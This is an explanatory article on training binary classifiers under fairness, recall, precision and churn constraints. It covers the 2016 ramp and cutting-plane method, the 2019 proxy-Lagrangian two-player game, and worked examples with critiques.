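# Maya Gupta and colleagues on training classifiers under fairness, recall and churn constraints

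## How fairness, recall and churn goals become constraints on prediction rates

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes, conventionally called positive and negative. It can be used to decide whether to grant a loan or remove a comment. Engineers usually train one by adjusting its parameters to minimize its mistakes on examples with known answers. Most deployments have further requirements. A bank may have to approve men and women at similar rates, a medical screen may have to catch nine cases in ten, and a company replacing a working model may want nearly all of its decisions to stay the same. In constrained training, engineers include such requirements in the training problem as limits that the finished classifier has to meet.

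Two papers from Google and its academic collaborators develop this approach for a wide range of requirements. *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints* (2016), by Gabriel Goh, Andrew Cotter, Maya Gupta and Michael Friedlander, deals with linear classifiers. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2019), by Cotter, Heinrich Jiang, Gupta, Serena Wang, Taman Narayan, Seungil You and Karthik Sridharan, extends the method to more complex models, including neural networks.

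Gupta joined Google in 2012 from the University of Washington, where she was an associate professor of electrical engineering. A Sloan Film Summit biography describes her as head of GlassBox, a Google research team working on controllable machine learning, and Wang's staff page, Google Research's *Serena Lutong Wang*, describes the two as working on controllable and interpretable systems. Gupta explained the idea to a general audience in September 2017, at a symposium of Google's People + AI Research group. This account of her talk relies only on live notes that paraphrase her, Joho the Blog's *Maya Gupta on controlling machine learning* (2017). One of her examples was a classifier that has to be as accurate in India as in the United States. According to the notes, she acknowledged that fairness can reduce accuracy, and her attitude was that users should say what they want and the engineers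 would do it.

### Prediction rates

A classifier of this kind computes a score for each example and labels the example positive if the score is above zero. Training minimizes a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse. The positive prediction rate of a classifier on a dataset D, written p⁺(D), is the share of D that it labels positive. The negative prediction rate, p⁻(D), is the share it labels negative, so the two rates add up to 1. D can be any collection of examples, including a subset selected by true label, country or sex.

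A rate constraint is a limit on a weighted sum of such rates over one or more datasets:

Σᵢ [ αᵢ · p⁺(Dᵢ) + βᵢ · p⁻(Dᵢ) ] ≤ κ

The user chooses the datasets, the weights α and β, and the limit κ. Goh and colleagues call the resulting inequality a dataset constraint and require the weights to be non-negative. This requirement rules out no constraints, because substituting p⁺ = 1 − p⁻ turns any negative weight into a positive one plus a constant. For example, the 80% rule in US law requires certain decisions to favor members of one group, A, at least 80% as often as members of another, B, so p⁺(A) ≥ 0.8 · p⁺(B). Moving everything to one side and replacing −p⁺(A) with p⁻(A) − 1 gives 0.8 · p⁺(B) + p⁻(A) ≤ 1, which has the required form.

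Many other goals fit the same pattern. In the table, n(D) is the number of examples in D, and a superscript plus or minus on D, A or B restricts that set to its truly positive or truly negative examples. O⁺ and O⁻ are the examples that the old model labels positive and negative. R⁺ and R⁻ are the truly positive and truly negative examples that the old model labels correctly.

| Goal | As a limit on rates | What the data must record |
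|---|---|---|
| Coverage | p⁺(D) ≤ κ | nothing beyond the examples |
| Recall | p⁺(D⁺) ≥ κ | true labels |
| Statistical parity | p⁺(A) = p⁺(B), usually with some slack | group membership |
| 80% rule | p⁺(A) ≥ 0.8 · p⁺(B) | group membership |
| Equal opportunity | p⁺(A⁺) ≥ κ · p⁺(B⁺) | group membership and true labels |
| Not worse off | p⁺(A) ≥ the old model's positive rate on A | group membership and old decisions |
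| Churn | [n(O⁺) · p⁻(O⁺) + n(O⁻) · p⁺(O⁻)] / n(D) ≤ κ | old decisions |
| Loss-only churn | [n(R⁺) · p⁻(R⁺) + n(R⁻) · p⁺(R⁻)] / n(D) ≤ κ | old decisions and true labels |
| Egregious or steering examples | p⁺(D⁺) ≥ κ and p⁻(D⁻) ≥ κ on a small chosen set | true labels for that set |

The simplest constraint is on coverage, the proportion of examples the classifier labels positive. A shop that can afford to post a printed catalog to only 10% of its customers sets the coverage limit κ at 0.1. Recall is the same proportion measured only on examples that are actually positive. Equal opportunity compares the recall of two groups, and equalized odds is stricter because it also compares their false positive rates. A "not worse off" goal compares a group's treatment with its own past treatment instead of with another group's.

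Churn is the share of examples on which a new classifier's decision differs from that of the model it replaces. It counts both old positives that turn negative and old negatives that turn positive. Some of these changes are desirable because they correct the old model's mistakes, so loss-only churn counts only the examples that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

Egregious examples are cases the operator would be embarrassed to get wrong. Engineers commonly give them extra weight in training, but Goh and colleagues point out that too large a weight distorts the classifier's behavior on similar cases, while too small a weight may leave the mistake in place. The right weight also changes as new data and features arrive. A constraint instead sets the share of these examples that the classifier must get right. Goh and colleagues still advise extreme care, since a few awkward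 examples can leave the problem without a solution. Steering examples use the same kind of constraint for a goal that is easier to illustrate than to define. According to Joho the Blog, Gupta described a person labeling 100 examples by hand, far too few to train on, and a constraint that the classifier get about 95% of them right.

Coverage and churn constraints need no true labels, as the right-hand column of the table shows. This is useful because labeling is expensive and unlabeled examples are often plentiful. The goals in one problem can also use different datasets. Goh and colleagues imagine a classifier that maximizes accuracy on a biased labeled sample, reaches 90% recall on each of 50 small datasets from 50 countries, keeps churn low on a large unlabeled set, and classifies 100 egregious examples correctly.

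### Precision, which is a ratio

Precision, the share of the classifier's positive labels that are correct, does not fit the pattern at first. Its denominator is the number of examples the classifier labels positive, and that number changes during training. (Recall divides by the number of true positives, which is fixed.) Goh and colleagues get round this by multiplying through. "Precision at least 90%" means

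n(D⁺) · p⁺(D⁺) ≥ 0.9 · [ n(D⁺) · p⁺(D⁺) + n(D⁻) · p⁺(D⁻) ].

Collecting terms gives 0.1 · n(D⁺) · p⁺(D⁺) − 0.9 · n(D⁻) · p⁺(D⁻) ≥ 0. Flipping the sign and substituting p⁺(D⁺) = 1 − p⁻(D⁺) then gives

0.1 · n(D⁺) · p⁻(D⁺) + 0.9 · n(D⁻) · p⁺(D⁻) ≤ 0.1 · n(D⁺).

Suppose the data hold 100 positive examples and the classifier finds 80. With 8 false alarms, the left side is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 8 = 9.2, within the limit of 10. A ninth false alarm raises it to 10.1 and breaks the constraint, which is correct because precision is then 80/89, just under 90%. A classifier that labels nothing positive also satisfies the rewritten constraint, with a left side of exactly 10, although its precision is undefined. A precision constraint therefore needs a recall or coverage goal beside it.

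The rewritten constraint holds only approximately for a classifier that makes its decisions partly at random. Both papers use such classifiers, and training controls their expected rates. The average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two models handles a batch. One model makes 99 correct positive labels and 1 wrong one, and the other makes 5 of each. Average correct positive labels divided by average positive labels is 52/55, or about 95%, which satisfies the constraint, but the average precision is (99% + 50%)/2, or 74.5%. The gap is much smaller when the classifier randomizes separately on each of a great many examples, but the constraint is still on what Goh and colleagues call a precision-like quantity.

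### Why churn costs labels

Users notice when decisions change, which is reason enough to limit churn, but Goh and colleagues add a statistical reason. Teams improve a deployed model in small steps and have to check at each step that the candidate is better. If they reuse one test set, the successive models gradually overfit to it, and the comparison becomes unreliable. It is safer to draw a fresh sample each time and pay people to label only the examples on which the two models disagree, so lower churn means fewer labels to pay for.

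The number of labels needed to confirm that a candidate model is better than the deployed one depends on churn. Suppose the deployed model is 70% accurate and the candidate 75%. At best, they disagree on 5% of examples and the candidate is right on all of those. A dozen or so labels are then enough to establish with 95% confidence that the candidate is better. At worst, only the deployed model is right on 25% of examples, only the candidate on 30%, and both on the remaining 45%. The models then disagree on 55% of examples, and the candidate is right on just over half of those, so confirming the improvement takes closer to 1,000 labels. The churn constraint uses unlabeled data, so adding it doesn't require more labels.

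### Constraints or penalties

An engineer could pursue every goal in the table without constraints by adding a penalty to the loss for each one. The penalty is a measure of how far the classifier misses the goal, multiplied by a fixed weight. But nobody can say in advance what recall a weight of 3 will produce, and adding a penalty for churn will change that recall. A requirement of 90% recall means the same thing whatever the other requirements are, which is the Google authors' main argument for constraints. Their algorithms still use weights internally, called Lagrange multipliers, one for each constraint. Training raises a multiplier while the classifier violates its constraint and lowers it when there is room to spare, so the user only has to set the target.

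Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same case for deep learning as a whole. They concede that for convex problems, roughly those with bowl-shaped loss and constraint functions, some fixed weight gives the same answer as the constraint. Neural network training is not convex, and neither are prediction rates, which change in jumps, so this equivalence applies to little of what the two Google papers attempt. *Position* uses a small example built from sines and cosines to show that in non-convex problems there may be no such weight. Even when a good weight exists, finding it takes repeated training runs, and it rarely works for another dataset or model.

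Their evidence on tuning is mixed. In one experiment they wanted a small image classifier to use at most half of its connections, and they searched for the penalty weight by repeatedly halving the interval. They trained seven models before one came within a percentage point of the target. But a bad weight did little harm to training accuracy here. The model that overshot most, keeping only 25.3% of its connections, still reached 99.97%, against 99.99% for the one they settled on.

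The multiplier method helped much more when Ramirez and colleagues reran a simulated problem from the 2019 paper. The data are 400 points in two dimensions, half in each class, and the model must favour one class at a level of at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, including zero, as fixed penalty weights and as step sizes, which control how fast the multiplier adjusts. With a penalty weight of 1, the model reached only 54%. At 2.15, the next value tried, it reached 75% but its accuracy fell to 74%, and at 4.6 it put nearly everything in one class. The multiplier method reached 70% for 15 of the 20 step sizes, with 84.25% accuracy. It missed the target only at the smallest step sizes, where the multiplier had not grown enough by the end of training.

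This is good evidence that step sizes are easier to tune than penalties, but weaker evidence that penalties cannot work. The multiplier settled at 1.83, between two neighboring penalty weights on the grid, so a finer search might have come close. The rerun also changed the constraint. Cotter and colleagues limited the share of actual decisions, whereas Ramirez and colleagues limited the average predicted probability, which is smooth enough for both methods to handle directly. The two quantities differ. With equal classes, putting 70% of the points in one class misclassifies at least 20% of all points, so accuracy could not exceed 80%. The accuracy was 84.25%, which means that at most 65.75% of the decisions went to the favored class, too few to meet a 70% requirement on decisions.

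Ramirez and colleagues also list difficulties with constraints, the approach they favor. Multipliers can oscillate, the step size still needs some tuning, and a model that meets its constraints in training may miss them on new data. The strongest objection is that people often do not know what level to demand. A limit can be so tight that the problem becomes unsolvable, or so loose that it achieves little. Ramirez and colleagues recommend methods that explore trade-offs among several objectives when nobody can name an acceptable level. The case for constraints is therefore strongest when the level comes from outside the training process, as with the 80% rule, a printing budget or the recall of the model already in service.

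### Writing a constraint that works as intended

A classifier can satisfy a carelessly written constraint in ways nobody wanted. Suppose a rule says that no group's false positive rate may exceed 125% of the overall rate, where the false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the classifier labels positive. If a group that makes up a fifth of all actual negatives has a rate of 10% while everyone else's is 5%, the overall rate is 6% and the limit is 7.5%, so the classifier fails. It could pass by lowering the group's rate to about 6.7%. It could also pass by raising everyone else's rate to 7.5%, which would raise the overall rate to 8% and the limit to 10% but leave the group no better off. If the second option reduces accuracy less, training will tend to produce it. A fixed ceiling of 7% for every group prevents this, because raising other groups' rates doesn't raise the limit.

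Zaldivar (2020), in *Setting Fairness Goals with the TensorFlow Constrained Optimization Library*, gives similar advice to users of Google's open-source software for these methods. If one of four groups is much harder to classify, the only way to equalize accuracy may be to make the classifier worse for the other three. Requiring a minimum accuracy for each group, such as 75%, is safer if the model can reach it. Constraints can also conflict. With a simple model, it may be possible to equalize both true and false positive rates across groups only at very low accuracy.

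Allowing some slack makes the constraints easier to satisfy, because exact equality is often arithmetically impossible. For example, a deterministic classifier can give groups of 7 and 10 people the same positive rate only by accepting everyone or no one. The form of the slack matters when rates are low. If one group's positive rate is 1%, an allowance of two percentage points lets the other group's rate fall to zero, while the 80% rule requires at least 0.8%.

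Small groups are also a problem because a rate computed from a few examples is noisy and slows training. In a dataset of Wikipedia discussion comments, only 1.3% mention a term related to sexuality, and many of those are toxic, so an unconstrained model learns to associate the topic with toxicity. Zaldivar recommends imposing the constraint on a separate dataset with a larger share of each group and keeping the original data for the main objective. In this example, the false positive rates on four sensitive topics fell significantly and accuracy barely changed.

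The right choice of constraint, as Zaldivar writes, depends on the policy goals or requirements of the problem and its users. Goals defined through labels also carry over any flaws in the labels. If a dataset records arrests in place of offenses, equal opportunity equalizes the treatment of people who were arrested rather than people who committed offenses. Statistical parity avoids this problem because it ignores labels, but that means it also ignores any real difference between the groups. Both constraints require data on who belongs to which group, and privacy rules may keep that information out of the dataset. Gupta raised this problem in her 2017 talk and called the research on working without group data messy. For example, making a model fairer by gender, where gender labels exist, may also make it fairer by race.

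## The 2016 algorithm for linear classifiers

Rate constraints are hard to train on because a prediction rate is an average of indicators, functions that equal 1 when a condition holds and 0 otherwise. Here the condition is a score above zero. A tiny change in the classifier's parameters usually moves no example's score across zero, so the rate's slope is usually zero, and training methods that rely on slopes can't use it to adjust the parameters. Goh and colleagues solved this problem approximately for linear classifiers, which compute the score f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ − b, a weighted sum of the features minus a threshold. They replaced the indicator with a smoother function and then split the resulting problem into a series of easier ones that existing software can handle.

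### The ramp

The replacement is the ramp function:

σ(z) = max{0, min{1, 1/2 + z}}

The ramp function is 0 for scores below −1/2, 1 for scores above 1/2, and rises in a straight line in between, so an example with a score of 0.2 counts as 0.7 of a positive.

This substitution can be read in two ways. In the first, the classifier labels an example positive if its score is above zero, and the ramp approximates that fixed rule, sometimes poorly. If every example in a dataset scores 0.1, the ramp gives a positive prediction rate of 60%, although the fixed rule labels all of them positive. In the second reading, the classifier randomly labels an example positive with probability σ(f(x)). The ramp is then exact, because the average of these probabilities is the expected positive prediction rate. Training is identical in both cases, and engineers choose between the rules only when they use the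 classifier.

The random rule has stronger theoretical support, because Goh and colleagues prove a limit on how far its expected rates can miss a constraint on new data. The limit shrinks with the square root of the dataset's size, but it is very loose. It includes the term 4X²/λ, where X is the length of the longest feature vector and λ is the strength of a penalty on large coefficients in w. In their Google experiment, λ was 10⁻⁷, so the term is 40 million for feature vectors of length 1 and rate weights that add up to 1. Dividing by the square root of 55,000 examples gives a limit of about 170,000 on the error in a rate that cannot exceed 1.

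A more common surrogate is the hinge, max{0, 1/2 + z}, which matches the ramp up to a score of 1/2 and then keeps rising. It is convex and therefore easier to minimize, but it can badly miscount positives. One example with a score of 9.5 adds as much to the total as ten examples with scores of 0.5. If a dataset of 100 examples has one with a score of 9.5 and the rest score below −1/2, the hinge puts the positive prediction rate at 10% instead of 1%. The ramp counts each example as at most one positive.

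### Majorization-minimization

The ramp's flat top makes the training problem non-convex. Goh and colleagues handle this with majorization-minimization, a general technique that replaces a difficult function with an easier upper bound, minimizes that bound, and then builds a new one at the resulting point.

The hinge and the constant 1 are both upper bounds on the ramp. The hinge equals the ramp for scores up to 1/2, and the constant equals it for scores of 1/2 or more. For each example, the algorithm uses the hinge if the current score is at most 1/2 and the constant otherwise, so the bound always equals the ramp at the current score. For negative prediction rates, it uses the mirror images of these bounds. Adding up the bounds gives a convex problem as long as no rate has a negative weight, which would turn an upper bound into a lower one. The 2016 paper therefore requires non-negative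 weights.

Suppose the current classifier meets its constraints when the ramp measures the rates. The bounds equal the ramp at this point, so the classifier also meets the constraints of the convex problem, which therefore has at least one feasible solution. Any solution to the convex problem has ramp rates no higher than the bounds, so it meets the original constraints too. A similar argument covers the objective. If h is the ramp objective and H its upper bound, then

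h(new) ≤ H(new) ≤ H(current) = h(current).

The first step holds because H is an upper bound, the second because the new classifier minimizes H, and the third because the two functions are equal at the current classifier. Repeating the process therefore cannot violate a constraint or worsen the objective.

The argument requires a starting classifier that already meets the constraints, and it does not show that the final classifier is the best possible. Suppose the starting classifier gives a score of 3 to an example that is actually negative. The constant 1 replaces that example's contribution to the false positive rate, so lowering its score gains nothing in the next convex problem. The score can fall only as a side effect of changes that help other examples. A different starting classifier might have scored the example at 0.3, where lowering the score still reduces the hinge term, and might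 have led to a different result. A NeurIPS reviewer of Goh and colleagues' paper noticed that such examples lose their influence and wrote that this made the scheme sound like a bad idea.

### Choosing the multipliers

Each pass still has to solve a convex problem with constraints. Goh and colleagues give each constraint j a Lagrange multiplier vⱼ and define

F(v) = the minimum over w and b of [ objective + Σⱼ vⱼ · (rate sumⱼ − κⱼ) ],

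where the objective and the rate sums use the convex bounds, and κⱼ is the limit in constraint j. With the multipliers fixed, the expression in brackets is a weighted sum of hinges plus the penalty on w. Minimizing it is the same as training a support vector machine (SVM), a standard type of linear classifier, with a separate weight for each example. Take the 80% rule for women relative to men, 0.8 · p⁺(men) + p⁻(women) ≤ 1. A multiplier of 0.5 adds a cost of 0.4 times the men's positive rate and 0.5 times the women's negative rate, and ordinary SVM software can do the rest.

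The remaining task is to find the multipliers that maximize F, because in a convex problem that maximum equals the best objective the constraints allow. For any one classifier, the expression in brackets is a straight-line function of the multipliers, and its slope in each multiplier is the amount by which the classifier violates the corresponding constraint. F is the minimum of these functions over all classifiers, so it never exceeds any of them.

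Suppose there is one constraint. A first SVM has an objective of 0.10 and violates the constraint by 0.05, while a second has an objective of 0.16 and satisfies it with 0.03 to spare. Their lines, 0.10 + 0.05v and 0.16 − 0.03v, cross at v = 0.75, where F can be at most 0.1375. The simplest version of the search trains its next SVM at that multiplier, adds the new line, and moves to the new highest point under all the lines. It stops when the upper bound at that point is close enough to the best value of F found so far. With several constraints the lines become planes, which is why this is called a cutting-plane method. Training the early SVMs only roughly saves time, and accuracy is needed only as the gap between the upper bound and the best value closes.

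Goh and colleagues prove how fast the algorithm converges in a version that picks the center of mass of the region under the planes instead of its highest point. They acknowledge that finding this center is unrealistic with many constraints. By their simplified count, which ignores logarithmic factors, training the SVMs for one convex problem takes on the order of dnm + dm²k²/ε operations, where d is the number of features, n the number of examples, m the number of constraints, k the number of datasets and ε the tolerance. If every constraint has its own dataset, as with recall targets for 50 countries, the second term grows with the fourth power of the number of constraints. This count is an upper limit, and actual running times could be much lower, but the paper doesn't report any.

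### Predicting income

The first experiment used the Adult dataset from the 1994 US census, with 32,561 training and 16,281 test examples. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from 123 features, including race, gender and education. The dataset has roughly six times as many high-earning men as high-earning women. Goh and colleagues limited the men's positive prediction rate to a chosen multiple of the women's; a multiple of 1.25 corresponds to the 80% rule. They started from a classifier with all coefficients at zero. Under the ramp, it labels everyone positive with probability 1/2, so the two groups' rates are equal and the constraint holds.

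They compared their method with one that Zafar and colleagues had proposed in 2015, which limits the difference between men's and women's average scores. Equal average scores do not guarantee equal rates of positive labels. For example, four of ten men might score 1 and the other six −1, while one of ten women scores 7 and the other nine −1. Both groups average −0.2, but 40% of the men and only 10% of the women get a positive label. The hinge has the same problem, but it is worse with raw scores because they have no limit in either direction.

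The ramp method was more accurate at every level of fairness and achieved ratios between the groups that the older method could not reach at any setting. It was also easier to control, because the requested ratio was a good guide to the ratio on the test data, while the older method's setting has no clear meaning. These results are averages over 100 runs. Goh and colleagues call their method "much more accurate," but their error plot runs from 15% to 20%, so the differences it shows are at most five percentage points.

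The comparison was also limited because Goh and colleagues tested their own SVM version of the Zafar constraint and did not try setting a separate score threshold for each group after training, a known alternative mentioned in their paper. They concede that adjusting a threshold can roughly handle simple problems, especially those with one constraint, and this experiment had only one.

### Replacing a model at Google

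The second experiment is closer to the method's intended use. Google had a working model that predicted whether to show a user a particular interface element, and the researchers wanted a more accurate replacement that had at least the same recall and changed few decisions. A fixed transformation expanded each example's 31 features to about 30,000, so a linear classifier on the expanded features could have curved boundaries in the original ones.

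| Dataset | Examples | How Google collected it | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| D₁ | 131,840 | Selected for labeling by active sampling, then labeled by hand | Minimize errors |
| D₂ | 53,877 | Random sample, labeled by hand | Minimize false positives and match the old model's recall |
| D₃ | 68,892 | Random sample, unlabeled | Keep churn below a target |

This division used all the data. D₁ is large but unrepresentative, so recall measured on it could be misleading. The researchers trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the rest. Their baseline was an SVM trained on D₁ and D₂ without constraints. They then moved its threshold to reach the required recall. They picked the λ that worked best for the baseline and used it for both methods, which if anything favored the baseline.

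With the fixed rule, the constrained classifier had lower churn and better accuracy than the baseline at every churn target, and it met the recall constraint. The accuracy result is more informative than the lower churn, which was expected because nothing in the baseline's training discouraged changed decisions. The experiment did not compare constraints with another method for reducing churn that Gupta and three other colleagues published the same year, so it does not show that constraints are the best method.

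The fixed rule also clearly outperformed the random rule, despite the theory. As expected, the random rule's churn was very close to the target on the training data, but it was further from the target on the test data. Goh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since the classifier had 30,000 parameters and D₃ was fairly small. The fixed rule's churn was well below the target in all but the strictest case.

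A likely reason is that random decisions add unnecessary changes near the boundary. Suppose the old model labels an example positive and the new one gives it a 70% chance of a positive label. The random rule changes the decision 30% of the time, while the fixed rule never does. If the old label is negative, the fixed rule always changes it and the random rule changes it only 70% of the time. Such cases should be rarer if the two models mostly agree. However, training no longer directly controls the fixed rule's rates. Its churn happened to fall below the target here, but the method does not guarantee this for other data or constraints.

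### The reviewers' objections

NeurIPS published six reviews of the paper by Goh and colleagues. Most reviewers liked the idea of turning practical goals into constraints, but several had doubts about the algorithm. One, who leaned toward rejection, objected that it trained only linear classifiers and asked whether a general solver could handle other models and goals. Another wrote that the experiments supported the general approach but did not justify the choice of algorithm. This reviewer suggested that a standard quadratic programming solver might be simpler than SVMs inside a cutting-plane search, because every part of the convex problem is piecewise linear except the quadratic penalty on w. A third wanted the computational cost in the main text, but it remained in the appendix.

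One reviewer made the most specific criticisms, asking for running times, the number of passes the algorithm needs, and a comparison with a 2005 method by Thorsten Joachims that uses the hinge for some of the same goals. The published paper mentions Joachims's method in one sentence but does not test it. It reports that the Google experiment took five passes but gives no running times.

The same reviewer asked why the authors had not simply used the hinge. The published paper answers with the argument about extreme scores, but neither experiment measures how much the ramp helps. The income experiment could have done this with little extra work, by comparing the classifier after the first pass with the final one to show what the later passes added. The coefficients all start at zero, so every score is zero and the algorithm uses the hinge for every example, which makes the first pass a hinge-constrained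 problem.

The 2019 paper by Cotter and colleagues answered the objection about linear models with a method that also trains neural networks. It also abandoned the nested solver whose design the reviewers had questioned. Cotter and Gupta had helped develop that solver, but the 2019 paper described it as slow and hard to scale beyond a handful of constraints. The new method trains by gradient steps and brings back smooth surrogates such as the hinge, but only to adjust the model, while the original rates determine the multipliers.

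## The two-player game and the proxy-Lagrangian

The 2016 solver relied on convexity, which neural network training lacks. Cotter and colleagues therefore started again from the Lagrangian, the same sum of objective and weighted constraints that the solver had used. Write g₀(θ) for the objective, a loss that depends on the model's parameters θ, and gᵢ(θ) for the i-th of m constraints, arranged so that the constraint holds when gᵢ(θ) ≤ 0. The Lagrangian is

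L(θ, λ) = g₀(θ) + Σᵢ λᵢ · gᵢ(θ), with every multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0.

L can be treated as the score in a game between two players, one choosing θ to make L small and the other choosing λ to make it large. The game is zero-sum, because whatever one player gains the other loses. The players are really two update rules inside one training program, but describing them as players lets researchers use what game theorists know about when such games converge.

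The λ-player gains by raising the multiplier on a violated constraint and lowering the multiplier on one satisfied with slack. The game settles when it reaches a pure Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone. The θ in any such pair solves the original problem. It satisfies every constraint, because otherwise the λ-player could still gain by raising a multiplier, and no other θ that satisfies the constraints has a lower loss. Convex problems have such a pair under mild conditions, but other problems may have none.

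### A game with no stable pair

Ramirez and colleagues give a small example, adapted from blog posts by Degrave and Korshunova. The task is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit, here 0.5. The cosine falls as x grows, so the best choice is the largest x that the limit allows, π/6, where cos x is about 0.866.

The Lagrangian is cos x + λ(sin x − 0.5). For any fixed λ, its graph arches upward between the two ends of the interval, so its lowest point is always at an end and never at the correct answer, π/6. Its value is 1 − 0.5λ at x = 0 and 0.5λ at x = π/2. While λ is below 1, the first player picks π/2, where the sine is 1 and exceeds the limit, so the λ-player raises λ. Once λ passes 1, the first player switches to 0, where the sine is far below the limit, so the λ-player lowers λ. At λ = 1 the two ends tie, but the λ-player would still change λ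 whichever end the first player picked.

The game has an equilibrium if the first player chooses at random. If it picks 0 and π/2 with equal probability, the expected sine is 0.5, which meets the limit exactly, and with λ = 1 neither player can gain by changing strategy. The expected loss is also 0.5, well below the 0.866 of the best single answer. However, half of the draws have a sine of 1, twice the limit. How much this matters depends on the constraint. A stochastic classifier draws one model from a set for each prediction. Over a large dataset, its positive prediction rate will be close to the models' average, so it can meet a limit on that rate even if some of its models break it. Averaging does not help with a memory limit on a phone, because any model that exceeds the limit will not fit.

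Instead of randomizing, Ramirez and colleagues used a controller to damp the multiplier's movements, and x then settled at the best single answer for every limit they tried. Without damping, x kept oscillating or got stuck at one end of the interval. Their method gives one model instead of a mixture, but with a higher loss of 0.866. It also needs a constraint with a usable slope, which prediction rates don't have.

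In a companion conference paper, *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2019) worked out much of the theory that the journal article uses. They acknowledge that Alekh Agarwal and colleagues had proposed a very similar Lagrangian algorithm for fair classification in 2018, which also produces a random mixture of models. They say their version differs mainly in covering a wider class of problems and providing a way to reduce the mixture to a few models.

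### A surrogate for one player only

The zero slopes of prediction rates are a separate difficulty. The θ-player learns by following slopes, so it needs a surrogate such as the hinge. If both players use the surrogate in the Lagrangian, as in the 2016 method with its ramp, the λ-player enforces the surrogate constraint instead of the real one. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan object to this because many constraints represent real-world rules. The 80% rule, for example, concerns the actual number of positive decisions, not a hinge approximation of it.

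In their solution, the θ-player trains on a surrogate, called a proxy constraint, while the λ-player uses the original constraint. The λ-player can do this because it doesn't need the slope of a rate. The slope of the Lagrangian with respect to λᵢ is gᵢ(θ), the current value of the constraint, which the program finds by counting decisions.

Suppose a classifier must label at least 55% of examples positive, so at most 45% negative. Of ten examples, six have a score of +0.5 and four a score of −0.5. The classifier labels 40% negative, so it meets the constraint, whose value is 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05. The standard hinge replaces the count of negative labels with the average of max{0, 1 − z}, where z is an example's score. (The hinge in the 2016 paper bends at 1/2 instead of 1.) The six positive examples contribute 0.5 each and the four negative ones 1.5 each, for an average of 0.9. The value of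 the hinge constraint is therefore 0.90 − 0.45 = +0.45, a large violation.

With a step size of 0.1, the true value lowers the multiplier from 1 to 0.995, while the hinge value raises it to 1.045. If both players use the hinge, the multiplier keeps rising and pushes more examples into the positive class, although the classifier already puts enough there. The hinge value also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling all ten scores lowers it from 0.45 to 0.35 without changing any decision.

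Cotter and colleagues demonstrated the problem on the 400 simulated points that Ramirez and colleagues later reused. The classifier had to put at least 55% of the points in one class. It put 80.5% there when both players used the hinge, and 55% when only the θ-player did. The classes are equal in size, so the first classifier got at least 30.5% of all points wrong, while a 55% share requires only 5% to be wrong. The simulation shows how badly the hinge can overshoot, but it is a toy problem that Cotter and colleagues designed to make the difference visible.

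### The two payoffs

Once the players use different versions of the constraints, they no longer share one score. In the proxy-Lagrangian, the θ-player minimizes

L_θ(θ, λ) = λ₁ · g₀(θ) + Σᵢ λᵢ₊₁ · g̃ᵢ(θ),

and the λ-player maximizes

L_λ(θ, λ) = Σᵢ λᵢ₊₁ · gᵢ(θ).

Here g̃ᵢ is the proxy for constraint i, and it must never be smaller than gᵢ. The vector λ now has m + 1 non-negative entries that add up to 1, so it lies in the (m+1)-dimensional simplex. The first entry is the weight on the objective, and the others are the weights on the constraints. Dividing a constraint's weight by the objective's gives a multiplier in the earlier sense.

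The objective does not appear in L_λ, so weight on it contributes zero. Weight on a violated constraint raises L_λ, and weight on a constraint satisfied with room to spare lowers it. The λ-player, which maximizes L_λ, therefore moves weight toward violated constraints, and back to the objective when the classifier satisfies every constraint.

This game is not zero-sum, and computer scientists know no efficient general method for finding a Nash equilibrium of such games. A weaker kind of equilibrium is enough, and its definition uses two measures of regret. A player's external regret is how much better it would have done, on average per round, by always making the best single choice. Its swap regret is how much better it would have done, on average, by applying the best fixed rule for replacing its choices, such as moving any weight on the objective to constraint 3. The rule can treat each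 entry of λ differently, so low swap regret is harder to achieve than low external regret.

A semi-coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution over θ and λ in which the θ-player has no external regret and the λ-player has no swap regret. In practice, the distribution is the record of all rounds, and both regrets are small but not zero.

### How the algorithm runs

To keep swap regret low, the λ-player maintains a square table M with m + 1 rows and columns. Column j says where to send the weight that currently lies on entry j, so each column adds up to 1. All entries start equal. The algorithm then repeats these steps for T rounds:

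1. Find the weights λ that the table leaves unchanged, so that Mλ = λ.
2. Choose θ to minimize L_θ for those weights, using the proxy constraints.
3. Measure the original constraints on that θ, and list their values after a zero for the objective.
4. Multiply each entry in row i and column j of M by exp(η · valueᵢ · λⱼ), where η is a step size, and rescale each column to add up to 1.

With one constraint, the table starts with four entries of 1/2, and the weights are 0.5 on the objective and 0.5 on the constraint. If the first θ violates the constraint by 0.2 and η is 1, the constraint's row is multiplied by exp(0.1), or about 1.105. After rescaling, each column contains 0.475 and 0.525, so the weight on the constraint is 0.525 for the next θ.

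Each column acts as a separate learning algorithm that searches for the best place to move its share of the weight. Because the table leaves λ unchanged, applying all of the columns' reassignments gives the same weights that the λ-player used. If every column has low external regret for its share, the λ-player has low swap regret.

### Why low regret limits the violations

The final classifier draws the model from round t with probability proportional to λ₁, the weight on the objective in that round. Each model from a round in which most of the weight was on violated constraints is therefore unlikely to be drawn.

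The proof that this classifier nearly meets its constraints is short. Take any constraint i, and consider the rule that moves all of the objective's weight to it and leaves the other weights alone. The objective's weight earns nothing, so in each round the rule would gain λ₁ · gᵢ(θ). If the λ-player's swap regret is at most ε_λ, the average of these gains is at most ε_λ too. Dividing by λ̄₁, the average weight on the objective, turns this average into the expected constraint value under the finished classifier's probabilities. So for every constraint,

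expected gᵢ ≤ ε_λ / λ̄₁.

The bound on the objective uses both players. Compare the θ-player's record with a fixed model θ* that meets all the proxy constraints. The proxy terms for θ* are at most zero, so its average score is at most λ̄₁ · g₀(θ*), and the θ-player's is at most its external regret ε_θ above that. The λ-player could have earned zero by putting all its weight on the objective, so its actual average is at least −ε_λ. The proxies are never smaller than the original constraints, which means that the proxy terms in the θ-player's score also average at least −ε_λ. Putting these together gives

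expected g₀ ≤ g₀(θ*) + (ε_θ + ε_λ) / λ̄₁.

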